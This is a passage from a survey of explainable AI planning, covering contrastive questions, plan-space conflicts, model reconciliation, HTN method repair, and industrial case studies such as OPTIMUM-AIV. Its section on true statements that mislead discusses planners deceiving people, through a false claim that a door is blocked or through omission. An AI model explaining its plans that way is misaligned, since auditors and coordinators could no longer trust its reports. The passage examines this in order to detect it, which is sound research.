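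Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, in *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions*, found that the result also depends on where replanning starts. In their example, two trucks each deliver one package. The user wants to keep a truck in reserve, and so suggests loading package 1 onto the truck that already has package 2. They tried several approaches:

- When the planner started again from the beginning, it put package 1 on the suggested truck and moved package 2 to the other one. Both trucks still left.
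- When it planned only from the suggested action onwards, one truck delivered both packages. But in a variant where one driver starts far away, the plan still waited for that driver to walk to the trucks, although the other driver could have done the job alone.
- When it planned the parts before and after the action separately, one truck delivered both packages and nobody waited.

The third approach can also fail, because replanning the first part may remove the circumstances that prompted the suggestion. In this example, the user wanted to know about using one truck, which a single loading action didn't express.

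### How much the extra planning costs

Few people will ask a second question if every answer takes much longer to compute than the original plan did. Krarup and colleagues tested whether answers take that long, using 840 randomly generated questions, ten of each type for each of 12 benchmark problems. The planner had three minutes per question, or six for the hardest problem.

For the questions the planner could answer, the median increase in planning time was under four seconds on every problem. In the worst case, planning took 117.4 seconds longer than it had for the original plan. Some constraints made planning faster because they ruled out unproductive parts of the search. The largest reduction was from 245 seconds to almost zero.

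The planner found no plan within the limit for 86 of the 840 questions. These included 30 of the 120 that required it to leave an action out, the type that people in the study asked most often. When the planner fails on a question of this type, the action may be essential, in which case "there is no other way" is the right answer, or the planner may have needed more time.

The researchers also added up to 12 constraints, one after another, to each of 30 problems. They left out questions that replace an action at a given point. With all 12 constraints, the planner still solved 20 of the problems within a five-minute limit. When planning became much slower, the cause was usually a single constraint rather than the gradual accumulation.

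In several of the harder problems, the alternative was better than the original. One random replacement shortened a plan from about 256 time units to 171. In such cases, the correct answer to "why A rather than B?" is that the planner should have used B. This can happen whenever a planner stops at a reasonably good plan, as most do on problems that involve time and quantities.

### By helicopter or by road

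These constraints apply to actions, but the main choice in an HTN planner is between methods. The same approach should work if the constraint removes methods instead. Take an invented domain with two ways to rescue an injured person:

| Method | Steps | Total |
|---|---|---|
| `air_rescue` | fly to the person (25 minutes), winch them aboard (15) | 40 minutes |
| `road_rescue` | drive to the person (70 minutes), carry them to the ambulance (20) | 90 minutes |

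The planner returns the helicopter plan, and a coordinator asks, "Why not by road?" The program removes `air_rescue`, plans again, and gets a plan that takes 90 minutes. It can then answer that going by road would take 50 minutes longer.

Removing `air_rescue` forces a rescue by road only if `road_rescue` is the only method left for the task. If the domain also had a `boat_rescue` that took 60 minutes, the planner would return a plan that uses the boat, and the coordinator would learn nothing about the road. To answer the coordinator's question, the program has to remove every method for this task except `road_rescue`. It should leave the `fly` action in the domain, since other tasks may still need the helicopter.

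The answer is true whether or not the planner considered the road, so it justifies using the helicopter in this model but doesn't explain why the planner chose it. If `road_rescue` had come first in the file and the planner had stopped at its first plan, the coordinator would have received the 90-minute plan. Asking "why not by helicopter?" would then have exposed the mistake.

The comparison also depends on the model being accurate. If the 70-minute drive comes from a map made before a landslide, the program will give the wrong difference without warning. And unless the planner guarantees the best plan, 90 minutes is only an upper limit on the time needed by road, since in a larger problem the planner might have missed a faster road plan.

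Fox and colleagues add that the program has to know which measure the person cares about. Suppose the same team must also deliver medicine to a village, which takes 30 minutes by helicopter and 120 by road, and that there is only one helicopter. The two plans then look like this:

| | Rescue complete | Medicine delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Helicopter does the rescue, then the medicine | 40 minutes | 70 minutes |
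| Ambulance does the rescue, helicopter takes the medicine | 90 minutes | 30 minutes |

The first plan finishes 20 minutes earlier overall, but someone mainly worried about the village would prefer the second. If the planner had minimised total time, the program could report that, and the coordinator could ask for a comparison by another measure.

### Wishes that exclude each other

Comparing two plans can also mislead. The helicopter could deliver the medicine first and complete the rescue after 70 minutes, but the table contains only one plan of each kind, so the coordinator might conclude that the medicine can arrive early only if the rescue goes by road. Some of the differences between the two plans have nothing to do with the road.

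Eifler, Cashmore and colleagues (2020), in *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation*, avoid this problem by asking what all the alternatives have in common. They call anything that is either true or false of a plan a plan property, such as "the rescue is complete within 60 minutes". Property p entails property q if every plan that satisfies p also satisfies q:

{plans that satisfy p} ⊆ {plans that satisfy q}

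The answer to "why doesn't the plan satisfy p?" is a list of what p would rule out. This list is based on all plans that meet the fixed goals within a cost limit, so changing the limit can change the list. In one example, a truck with 13 units of fuel can deliver any two of three packages but not all three, so delivering the first means giving up at least one of the others. With 16 units, it can deliver all three.

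To find such conflicts, the program looks for minimal unsolvable goal subsets, which are sets of wishes that no plan can meet together, but where dropping any one wish makes the rest possible. One of its two search methods starts with all the wishes and uses a planner to check whether they are possible together. If they aren't, it removes one wish at a time and tests each smaller set until it reaches sets that are possible.

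The coordinator in the rescue example might have three wishes:

- A: the rescue is complete within 60 minutes
- B: the medicine arrives within 60 minutes
- R: the rescue goes by road

No plan satisfies all three wishes. Each can be met on its own, but B and R are the only pair that can be met together, so the minimal conflicts are {A, R} and {A, B}. The first answers the coordinator's question, since no rescue by road can finish within 60 minutes. The second corrects the false conclusion from the table. A prompt rescue rules out prompt medicine because the helicopter can't do both jobs in time, so the coordinator has to decide which is more urgent.

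Wishes can concern how a plan works as well as what it achieves. In another example from Eifler and colleagues, a user asks why the trucks don't avoid a busy road, and the answer is that one truck could not then deliver all the packages. Eifler and Hoffmann (2020) built a web tool around this method, described in *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations*, and tried the tool out on six planning researchers. Users can make some wishes compulsory, look at the resulting plan, and ask why it doesn't meet the others. The tool shows only conflicts with wishes that the current plan satisfies, so users see what they would have to give up.

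These answers take more work to compute than a single alternative plan, because the number of sets of goals to test can double with each extra goal. Eifler and colleagues tried to find every conflict among the goals of 1,517 benchmark tasks. They set the cost limit at a quarter, a half or three quarters of the cost of the cheapest known plan for all the goals. With half an hour per task, the most successful of their four program settings finished 1,026 tasks at the lowest limit, 714 at the middle one and 580 at the highest. Higher limits are harder because they allow more plans. Many tasks had only a handful of conflicts, but in one domain, where a robot carries balls between rooms, the average at the lowest limit was 783. A question about particular goals usually has a much shorter answer and takes less time. *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies*, by Eifler, Steinmetz and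 colleagues, presents faster algorithms for the same analysis.

The program identifies conflicts without giving the reasons for them, so it can establish that A excludes R without including the 70-minute drive in its explanation. Eifler and colleagues regard explaining why conflicts arise as an open problem, and suggest adding properties that would show the causal chain between A and R.

### Questions about methods

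*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) applies Krarup and colleagues' contrastive approach to systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change. These hybrid systems are unrelated to the hybrid planning of Seegebarth and colleagues. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) proposes an algorithm that describes only the differences between two plans, so that the explanation takes less time to deliver.

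Little work seems to address contrastive questions about the methods of an HTN planner. The closest recent work is probably the 2026 paper on BDI agents, whose goal-plan trees include untaken options. Eifler and colleagues' properties can refer to the actions in a plan, so they can distinguish a flight from a drive, but not two decompositions that produce the same actions, as in the earlier example where one flight could belong either to delivering medicine or to surveying floods.

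An HTN version would also need to determine which parts of the plan a question applies to. If a plan contains five rescues and the coordinator asks why the third doesn't go by road, removing `air_rescue` from the domain would change all five. The program could instead give the third rescue its own task name, with `road_rescue` as its only method, and keep the same methods for the other four. The planner might still carry out the others differently, since the third rescue no longer needs the helicopter.

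## What if the person and the planner have different models of the task?

A plan can look wrong to someone who has different beliefs about the domain, even if every recorded reason behind it is correct. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm, that has to carry a block to another place. It plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A person who doesn't know that the robot topples over if it moves with its arm out would expect it to skip tucking in its arm.

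A causal link from tucking to moving contains the fact this person is missing. But a long plan has hundreds of links, and a program that doesn't account for what the person believes can't determine which one to mention. Sometimes no link will help, as when the person thinks the robot could throw the block, because throwing isn't in the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation that refers only to the planner's own model a "soliloquy".

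Their alternative is model reconciliation, which explains a plan by correcting the person's model of the domain until the plan makes sense in it. The contrastive method of Krarup and colleagues instead constrains the planner's model. A planner could also avoid the need for an explanation by choosing a plan the person would expect, even if that plan is suboptimal. The Fetch can't do this because the expected plan would tip it over.

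### An explanation as a set of changes

Mᴿ is the planner's model of the task, and Mᴴ is the planner's estimate of the person's model. The program writes each model as a list of statements, such as "moving has the precondition that the arm is tucked". An explanation is a set of changes to Mᴴ, each of which either adds a statement that is in Mᴿ or removes one that isn't.

Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if the plan doesn't work there, and let C*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in M. The planner's plan π is optimal in its own model, so C(π, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ). If M′ is the person's model after the changes, they count as an explanation when

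C(π, M′) − C*(M′) < C(π, Mᴴ) − C*(Mᴴ).

The plan has to look closer to the best one than it did before. In the Fetch example, if each step counts as 1, the person sees a 4-step plan where 3 steps would do, so the gap is 1.

The person's model differs from the robot's in three ways. It leaves out that

- (a) moving requires a tucked arm
- (b) moving requires a lowered torso
- (c) tucking the arm also lowers the torso

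The person does know that the robot has a separate `crouch` action for lowering its torso. With three differences, there are eight possible sets of facts to tell them:

| Facts told | Cheapest plan in the person's model | Is the robot's plan optimal there? |
|---|---|---|
| none | pick up, move, put down | no, one step too many |
| a | pick up, tuck, move, put down | yes |
| b | pick up, crouch, move, put down | no, it leaves the torso up |
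| c | pick up, move, put down | no, one step too many |
| a, b | pick up, tuck, crouch, move, put down | no, it leaves the torso up |
| a, c | pick up, tuck, move, put down | yes |
| b, c | pick up, tuck or crouch, move, put down | yes |
| a, b, c | pick up, tuck, move, put down | yes |

Telling the person only that moving requires a tucked arm is enough. But if they later learn that moving also requires a lowered torso (row "a, b"), the plan looks wrong again.

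Chakraborti and colleagues define four requirements for an explanation. It is complete if the plan is optimal in the person's updated model, so C(π, M′) = C*(M′). It is monotonic if the plan also stays optimal whichever of the remaining differences the person learns about later. Conciseness means that it contains few changes, and computability that the planner can find it without too much work. These requirements conflict, which leads to several kinds of explanation:

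| Kind | Contents | Always complete? | Always monotonic? | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | every difference in the actions that the plan uses | no | no | a, b, c |
| Model patch | every difference between the models | yes | yes | a, b, c |
| Minimally complete | the fewest changes that make the plan optimal | yes | no | a |
| Minimally monotonic | the fewest changes that make it optimal and keep it so | yes | yes | b, c |

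The plan patch happens to be complete here, but it would not correct a false belief about throwing. Several explanations of one kind can tie for shortest. Chakraborti and colleagues give b and c as the minimally monotonic explanation, but a and c would also meet their definition. A person might find a and c more satisfying, since b and c leave crouching as an equally good alternative to tucking. According to *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), users value theoretically equivalent explanations differently, and more research is needed on how to choose among them.

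### Searching for the shortest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the person's model and makes one change at a time. After each change, it runs a planner to check whether the plan it is explaining is now optimal. It prioritizes changes to actions in either that plan or the one the person would expect, because no other single change could complete the explanation.

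The search for a minimally monotonic explanation starts with the planner's model. The program removes facts the person doesn't know for as long as the plan stays optimal, and the facts it can't remove make up the explanation. If a set of removals makes the plan suboptimal, the program can skip every larger set that contains it. With ten differences between the person's model and the planner's, there are 1,024 possible models. In four block-stacking problems, this rule reduced the number the program had to examine to between 32 and 128.

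Chakraborti and colleagues tested both searches on four problems in each of three domains. These are the ranges of the results:

| | Blocks | Rover | Logistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between the models | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Size of the plan patch | 4–8 | 9–10 | 5 |
| Size of the minimally complete explanation | 2–3 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
| Time to find it (seconds) | 12–127 | 13–105 | 71–100 |
| Size of the minimally monotonic explanation | 3–5 | 1–2 | 4–5 |
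| Time to find it (seconds) | 305–1,101 | 2,018–3,801 | 9–14 |

In the first two domains, a person would need to hear only a small part of what they didn't know, but in logistics they would need to hear nearly all of it. The time needed to find an explanation rises steeply with the number of differences between the models. With three differences, the program found minimally complete explanations for four block problems in 2 to 19 seconds each. With ten, it took under a minute for the easiest problem and almost two hours for the hardest.

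Most of that time goes into checking that no plan with a lower cost exists, so Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a quicker test. The plan must work in the updated model, and each of its actions must supply at least one causal link. In addition, either the plan must have a lower cost than it had in the person's original model, or the plan the person expected must no longer work. These conditions don't guarantee that the plan is optimal. In two logistics problems, the test accepted explanations with three changes, although the shortest complete ones had five.

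No people took part in these tests. The researchers made each "human" model by deleting preconditions and effects at random, and real misunderstandings probably follow more of a pattern. For example, someone who has never worked with a mobile robot may not know any of the facts about its balance.

Sreedharan, Bercher and Kambhampati (2022), in *On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations*, proved that model reconciliation is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it is probably harder than any problem in NP. The program has to find a set of changes and check that no better plan exists under them, and each step is hard by itself.

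Sreedharan and Bercher (2026), in *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems*, report that most programs still search blindly through the possible changes. They turn the problem into a contest between two planning agents, a leader and a follower. The leader chooses which facts to tell the person and then carries out the plan. The follower wins if the plan fails or if the follower can reach the goal in fewer steps. The explanation is a set of facts that leaves the follower no way to win.

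Sreedharan and Bercher tested this on 100 problems in which the person was wrong about five facts in the initial state. Both the contest and a blind search solved all 100 within the 30-minute limit for each. A different approach, which restates the problem for a planner that handles actions with uncertain outcomes, solved only 18. The contest was faster than blind search on the block problems, averaging 2 to 7 seconds compared with 9 to 16. On the largest air-travel problems, it took 328 seconds and blind search took 50. They think blind search did well because the explanations were short, averaging between one and four changes.

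*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) uses logic instead of plans and costs. The planner and the person each have a set of logical statements, and only the planner's set implies some conclusion, such as that the plan is optimal. An explanation is a set of the planner's statements that makes the conclusion follow once the person accepts them. The algorithm looks for groups of the planner's statements whose removal would leave the conclusion unproved. Every explanation must include at least one statement from each group, and the smallest set that does so is the shortest explanation. This approach was faster than earlier methods when explanations were long or the two models differed a lot. In the 2026 comparison, a later version solved 70 of the 100 problems, including all the block problems but only five of the 25 in the air-travel domain.

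### What if nobody knows what the person believes?

All these searches need Mᴴ, which a planner can't observe directly. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that somebody had supplied it in the same formal language as the planner's own model, but acknowledged that in practice the program would have to learn it. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the assumption unrealistic for robots that help people in daily life, because a user would have to state everything they believe.

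Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, make the weaker assumption that the person's model is a simplified version of the planner's, with some kinds of fact left out. The program has no information about which kinds are missing, so it considers a lattice of models, from the planner's own at the bottom to the one that leaves out the most at the top. Each step up the lattice removes one kind of fact.

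In their example, a rover on Mars plans to visit its lander, recharge, drive to a rock and take a sample. An operator, who may not know about the rover's battery levels or storage, asks why it doesn't drive straight to the rock. The program first discards every model in which the direct route would fail, since the operator evidently thinks it would work. It then looks for an explanation that would convince someone who holds the most simplified of the remaining models, because the same explanation will convince anyone who knows more. The program explains that taking a sample requires the battery to be above 75%, and it doesn't need to mention the storage.

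If the person suggests several alternatives, the program has to rule out all of them, and finding the smallest explanation is then NP-complete. A quicker method repeatedly picks the kind of fact that requires the fewest changes to the person's model for each alternative it rules out. In a rover domain with four alternatives to rule out, the exact search took an average of 204 seconds and found explanations with 10.9 changes. The quicker method took 49 seconds and needed 11.4 changes. Explaining everything would have taken 193 changes.

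The same approach can match the explanation to the listener. Sreedharan and colleagues programmed a robot to put away groceries, and it needed a person's help to get a jar of sugar onto a high shelf. A novice who asks why learns that the robot can't reach the shelf. An expert who suggests gripping the jar lower learns that this would make the arm hit the table.

This method assumes that the person's model may be missing facts but contains no false ones. It can add a battery requirement that an operator didn't know about, but it can't correct the operator's belief that the rover recharges while driving. Sreedharan and colleagues left the problem of incorrect models for later work.

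Other researchers drop different parts of the original assumption:

- Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019), in *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, do without a written model of the person. A program learns to predict which information would clear up the person's confusion.
- *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) gives the person's beliefs probabilities. The score of an explanation depends partly on how probable its contents are according to those beliefs.
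- In *On Model Reconciliation* (2022), the robot works out the person's model through dialogue. If the person objects that an action can't happen because some fact is not true at that point, the robot infers that the person regards the fact as a precondition.
- *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* also proceeds step by step. The person proposes a plan, the program explains why it won't work, and the person updates their model and tries again. This continues until the person's model contains no more plans to propose.

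The last two approaches seem best suited to an auditor, who can usually say what looks wrong with a plan but would struggle to write a complete model of the domain. They take more of the auditor's time, though, and an auditor who sees nothing wrong will not start the dialogue.

A further assumption is that the person plans as well as the program does. A complete explanation gives the person enough facts to work out that no better plan exists, but few people could do this for a plan with 50 steps. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest allowing for a person who considers only a few good plans, or who accepts any plan close enough to the best. The operator's question about the rover avoids this problem because the operator only has to check that one route fails.

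### When the person lacks a method

The models in this research contain actions, facts and costs. In hierarchical planning, the person's model also has methods, which may differ from the planner's in several ways. Suppose a planner uses the method `air_rescue` to rescue someone by helicopter. A coordinator may never have heard of air rescue, or may wrongly think it includes a doctor. They may also know of a `boat_rescue` method that the service has abandoned, and wonder why the planner didn't use it.

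The definitions could cover these cases if the list of statements also included "`air_rescue` is a method for `rescue`" and "`fly` is a step of `air_rescue`". The plan would then make sense to the coordinator if their updated methods could produce it and no plan of lower cost. It is less clear what would count as a short explanation, because a new method with eight steps could count as one change or nine. Some of those steps might also be abstract tasks for which the coordinator has no method.

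Optimality is also too weak a test for a hierarchical plan. The site manager, for example, thinks the basement floor belongs with the foundations, but the planner puts it under "decorate". Both sets of methods could produce the same jobs at the same cost, so the plan would be optimal in both models and the program would give no explanation. The manager could then cancel the floor by accident by cancelling "decorate". To prevent this, the program would have to compare the decomposition trees as well as the plans.

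Work on model reconciliation deals mainly with preconditions, effects and initial facts. The planner in *Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) combines HTN methods with reasoning about a person's mental state, but its purpose is to plan joint tasks. The closest work on differences between methods is research on repairing faulty domain descriptions.

In *Change the World*, Lin and Bercher start with a plan that a user believes should be valid but that the planner's methods can't produce. They ask whether adding or deleting actions in the methods could make the plan valid. This problem is NP-complete even when every method has a fixed order of steps. It usually remains NP-complete if the user also says which methods should have produced the plan, but it becomes tractable if each of those methods decomposes a different task. Lin and Bercher point out that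 such changes reconcile the planner's model with the one the user wants, and can serve as explanations.

In their setting, the user supplies the plan and the planner has the faulty model. To explain a plan to a coordinator, a program could swap these roles, treating the coordinator's methods as faulty and finding the repairs that would let those methods produce the planner's plan. Those repairs would be what the coordinator needs to learn.

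However, a repair only has to make the plan possible, so it may not match the planner's model. Suppose the coordinator thinks that `rescue` consists of `drive` and an abstract task `evacuate`, and that `evacuate` consists of `carry`. The planner's plan is to drive, splint the patient's leg and carry the patient. Adding `splint` to either method produces this plan, but only one of those changes matches the planner's methods. If the program wrongly added `splint` to `evacuate`, the coordinator might expect a splint in every evacuation. Model reconciliation avoids this by allowing only changes that agree with the planner's model, and an HTN version would need the same rule.

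It would also need to show that the plan the coordinator expected is not valid. In *Was Fixing This Really That Hard?*, Lin and Bercher (2023) consider repairs based on two lists, one of plans the methods should allow and one of plans they shouldn't. The planner's plan could go on the first list and the boat rescue on the second. Depending on the version, the problem's complexity ranges from NP to Σ₂ᵖ, the class that contains ordinary model reconciliation.

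Lin, Höller and Bercher published the first program for repairing methods in *Modeling Assistance for Hierarchical Planning* (2024). It finds actions that are missing from methods by turning the repair into another HTN planning problem. In *Automated Repair of Totally-Ordered Hierarchical Task Network Domains via Context-Free Grammars* (2026), Lutalo and Bercher use a language model instead. Their program discards the methods that could not contribute to the plan and replaces all names with arbitrary symbols. It then prompts the model for the actions to insert and checks that the repaired methods can produce the plan.

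With OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model that newer ones have since surpassed, this program repaired 145 of 156 benchmark domains. The earlier program repaired 57, or 76 when it didn't have to find the shortest repair. The language model found a shortest repair in 42 of the 57 domains where that length is known. Because the model is given only symbols, it can't use common sense to judge whether an insertion is plausible, though Lutalo and Bercher suggest using such knowledge in future. They also leave missing methods to later work. The program could therefore help a coordinator who is missing one step of `air_rescue`, but not one who doesn't know about `air_rescue` at all.

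### True statements that mislead

A minimally complete explanation tells people only as much as they need to accept the plan. Chakraborti and colleagues consider this useful. Doctors likewise tell patients less than they tell colleagues, and schools teach Newton's physics before Einstein's. But someone who has to approve a plan may want to know facts that the explanation leaves out. A person told only that the Fetch must tuck its arm to move doesn't know that tucking lowers the torso, and might leave something fragile underneath. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach to explanation, raises the possibility that minimal explanations are lies by omission.

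Requiring monotonic explanations partly solves the problem, because nothing the person later learns about the planner's model will make the plan look worse by the measure the planner minimises. But it doesn't cover anything that measure leaves out. If a planner minimises time, and the person doesn't know that the helicopter will fly low over a hospital at night, a monotonic explanation can omit the flight path. A model patch would include it, along with every other difference between the models. A program could offer the short explanation first and let the person ask for the rest, as long as it made clear that there was more.

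The program could also persuade people with false statements. Chakraborti and colleagues' searches can't produce these, because every change has to agree with the planner's model, but the researchers note that a planner without this restriction could deceive people. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* (2018) describes a case where deception would be tempting. A rescue team is searching a building after an earthquake, and a teammate with the old floor plan asks why they are taking such a roundabout route. The true explanation has to list several piles of rubble, because if it mentioned only one, another short route would still seem open. It would be quicker to say that the door on the left is blocked, which is false but makes the route look sensible.

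An auditor with access to the planner's model can detect this kind of lie by checking each statement against the model. Omissions are harder to detect because everything in the explanation is true. The auditor would have to know what the program assumed about their beliefs, and then check which differences it left out.

Model reconciliation can also mislead when the planner is wrong. Suppose a coordinator has seen a landslide block a road, and the planner, working from an old map, sends an ambulance that way. The plan looks impossible to the coordinator, so the program searches for changes to the coordinator's model that would make the plan look optimal, and it reports that the road is open. By the definitions, this explanation is complete, concise and in agreement with the planner's model. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a person to dispute an explanation and get the planner's model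 changed instead, but their algorithms change only the person's model. The coordinator can still use the explanation, since it identifies the exact belief on which the two models differ.

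## Do recorded reasons and explanations help people check plans?

Engineers who built parts of the Ariane 4 rocket planned their work with a tool designed to record the reasons behind a plan, but the published accounts don't show whether those reasons helped them. In a survey of 42 people, explanations helped participants answer questions about a plan. There is very little evidence on whether recorded reasons help people find faults in a plan. An auditor needs to know this too, because someone can answer questions about a plan correctly and still approve it when it won't work.

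### A tool for assembling spacecraft

The engineers' tool was OPTIMUM-AIV. Three companies built it for the European Space Agency (ESA) together with AIAI, the Edinburgh institute behind O-Plan. AIV stands for assembly, integration and verification, the work of putting a spacecraft together and testing it. AIAI designed the tool's plan representation, drawing on Nonlin and O-Plan.

Parrod and Valera explain in *Optimum-AIV, A Planning Tool for Spacecraft AIV* that people in this work need to know the reasons for a plan because one team may draw it up and another take it over later in the project. Ordinary planning software also encourages schedulers to add fixed orderings between jobs that could otherwise run in parallel, which avoids having to track shared resources but hides the reason for the order. Suppose two tests need the only vibration table, so the scheduler puts one before the other.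 If a second table becomes available, the team that inherited the plan can't tell that the ordering is no longer needed.

Arentoft, Parrod and colleagues (1991), in *OPTIMUM-AIV*, describe the design as it stood in January 1991, some months before delivery. The tool was to record:

- which activity produces each state of the spacecraft that a later activity needs, and the other ways of producing it that the planning process had considered
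- why activities come in a certain order
- the purpose of each activity or link added to the plan
- the user's justifications for decisions that resolved a conflict

Much of this resembles Nonlin's goal structure, but the user's justifications are an important addition, because people made many of the decisions.

In one of the paper's examples, an activity requires the housekeeping module to be connected to the data-handling subassembly. If the subassembly failed a test and had to go back to its supplier, the tool could use its record to find the activities that need this connection. According to Arentoft and colleagues, the record would also help an engineer find alternative activities, constraints that could be relaxed, and work to do early while the team waited.

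The engineer, not the tool, repaired the plan. Discarding the old plan and generating a new one was not acceptable, because the team had already booked facilities and agreed dates with other organisations. Repair was to work like this:

1. The engineer enters the progress so far.
2. The tool compares it with the schedule and finds the parts of the plan that any problem affects.
3. The tool displays relevant information and offers standard remedies for that type of problem.
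4. The engineer changes the plan.
5. The tool checks that the new plan is consistent.

Arentoft and colleagues assumed that engineers could solve these problems themselves. They expected engineers to use the tool to save time, avoid forgetting anything and try out different solutions.

The tool could do part of the checking without any explanation. It computed the spacecraft's state after each activity and compared that state with what the next activities needed. If one activity undid something that a later one relied on, the tool reported a conflict. With existing project management software, users had to check this themselves. Engineers could also write general rules, such as Parrod and Valera's example that the mechanical integration of any element must come before a test of that element. The tool applied these rules after computing the schedule. One such rule gives the reason for many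 orderings, so engineers don't have to justify each one separately.

### What the engineers valued

Parrod and Valera report that Matra Marconi Space, which helped build OPTIMUM-AIV, used it to plan the production of Ariane 4's vehicle equipment bays. Several bays could be in production at once, competing for the same workers and materials. ESA was also trying the tool in pilot projects. The tool was supposed to record its reasons to help when a plan had to change because equipment was unavailable or a test had failed. AIAI's project page, *Optimum-AIV*, describes the Ariane work as operational and says its plans often had to change for these reasons.

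However, the Ariane managers gave four main reasons for choosing the tool, and none of them mentions recorded rationale:

- It could hold a wealth of information about the constraints on the work.
- It gave good support in resolving conflicts over resources.
- It presented information clearly and let managers compare several scenarios.
- It handled both the schedule and the allocation of equipment between bays.

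The records may have contributed to the support with conflicts, but the managers described that support in terms of competing demands for resources. A tool could handle such demands without storing why each activity was in the plan.

Tate (1996), in *Responsive Planning and Scheduling Using AI Planning Techniques*, presents OPTIMUM-AIV as a deployed application of AI planning and lists the record of users' decisions among its techniques. But neither Tate nor the tool's developers describe an engineer looking up a recorded reason to repair a plan, or give figures for the time saved or mistakes avoided. The Ariane case therefore shows that a planner designed to keep its rationale could be useful in industry, but not that the rationale made it useful.

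### Demonstrations in industry and the military

PLANIT, an earlier British project, involved twenty-six organisations and had support from a government research programme. It produced a prototype in the 1980s. Tate (1993), in *Putting Knowledge Rich Plan Representations to Use*, describes its main product, the Interactive Planners' Assistant. The assistant didn't generate plans. Tate says it was connected to three existing systems: a project management tool, a process planner from Jaguar Cars and a job scheduler from the UK Atomic Energy Authority.

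The assistant could tell a user what a step was for and how it related to other steps and to the resources they used. It could also suggest valid changes, apply them one at a time and report the consequences of each. Users could therefore ask what would happen if they changed the plan, long before researchers proposed contrastive explanation as a research programme for planning.

In the demonstration, a company had to build a tanker truck. The domain description included three ways to make the tank's end cap: spinning, pressing, and rolling and welding. When the chosen method ran into difficulties on the shop floor, the assistant proposed another, so the company could change the project plan and avoid a bottleneck. Tate contrasts this with typical project software, which would have changed the times or resources but kept the same method.

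A scheduler given only a six-day duration for "make end cap" can do little except move the job to another time. If the plan also contains the job's purpose and the alternative methods, a person checking it can ask whether the company should be making the cap that way. But the PLANIT demonstration used a single example, so it is unclear how often users would find a better method or be misled by an incomplete list of alternatives.

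O-Plan's military applications were demonstrations too. *An Engineer's Approach to the Application of Knowledge Based Planning and Scheduling* (Tate, Drabble and Dalton, 1995) describes a three-year logistics project sponsored by the US Advanced Research Projects Agency and the Air Force's Rome Laboratory. The Edinburgh group also demonstrated O-Plan on the evacuation of civilians from a danger zone, with people and the program sharing control of the planning. The group identified several roles for users so that it could support each one appropriately.

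This kind of demonstration can show that a program handles a realistic problem. To find out whether its recorded reasons help people check plans, researchers would have to compare people who have them with people who don't.

### Capturing the reasons of military planners

In 2009, the International Technology Alliance, a research programme sponsored by the US Army and the UK Ministry of Defence, was developing the Collaborative Planning Model, a format for plans shared by people at different levels of command. In an evaluation that year, two planners each worked out part of a larger plan to seize a river crossing. The planners supplied reasons as they worked, and some of these were recorded by hand.

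One planner had to choose units to secure both banks of a river. For the near bank, the planner chose an armoured squadron because the enemy had to be removed and the squadron was the strongest unit available. For the far bank, the planner chose an infantry company because the squadron would have needed a bridge to cross, and the planner assumed that nobody would build one in time.

A finished plan would contain only the two assignments. Afterwards, the researchers turned the argument for the infantry company into a structure that a program could follow:

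| | Statement | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | There is no bridge | fact |
| 2 | This will not change in time | assumption |
| 3 | The armoured squadron can't be used | 1 and 2 |
| 4 | All relevant information is available | assumption |
| 5 | The infantry company is the best choice | 3 and 4 |
| 6 | The commander accepts line 5 | decision |
| 7 | The infantry company gets the task | 5 and 6 |

If engineers finish a bridge early, a reader can see that line 2 no longer holds and that the choice of infantry should be reconsidered. A causal link would show only what the company's action contributes to the plan. Line 4 is also useful because planners seldom state their assumption that their information is complete.

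The researchers kept the recommendation in line 5 separate from the decision in line 6. They regarded a decision as belonging to a person and having no logical justification of its own. An auditor can dispute the facts and assumptions behind the recommendation, but anyone who wants to know why the commander accepted it has to ask the commander.

They then used the structure to trace a conflict between the two planners' parts of the plan. They linked the choice of infantry to the minimum time needed to secure the far bank, and added durations to the other part until the two parts had conflicting demands for resources. A program traced the conflict back through the recorded dependencies to the choice of infantry and the assumptions behind it. It could also hide everything that had not contributed to the conflict.

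This would help a staff officer who has to reconcile two plans written by different people. But the researchers invented the link between infantry and time for this test and did the tracing themselves. Although the planners' reasons were real, the evaluation didn't show that other planners could use them to find or resolve a conflict.

### The cost of writing reasons down

The researchers on the Collaborative Planning Model could record reasons as free text or as structured statements. Free text, like the planner's own words about the bridge, takes little effort to write, but a program can do little with it except display it. Structured statements let a program trace dependencies and check the plan, but somebody has to enter them correctly or build software that makes this easy. The researchers didn't know which form would suit military planners, especially during an operation.

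Designers who record design rationale face a similar choice. Polyak and Tate cite Lee and Lai, who describe a trade-off between how much a notation can express, how easily people can use it, and how easily computers can use it. They conclude that an organisation should choose a notation according to its needs. For example, a small team that wants to remember why it booked a test chamber could use free text, but an agency that wants a program to find every activity affected by a cancelled booking needs something more formal.

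How often somebody has to record reasons also matters. A statement about the domain, such as "painting comes before varnishing because paint drips", can serve every later plan that uses the method. The reason for preferring infantry at one river on one day applies only to that choice, so a planner has to record it during the work, when time may be short. Decision rationale is therefore likely to take more effort per plan than the reasons behind methods, and planning programs are also worst at recovering it afterwards.

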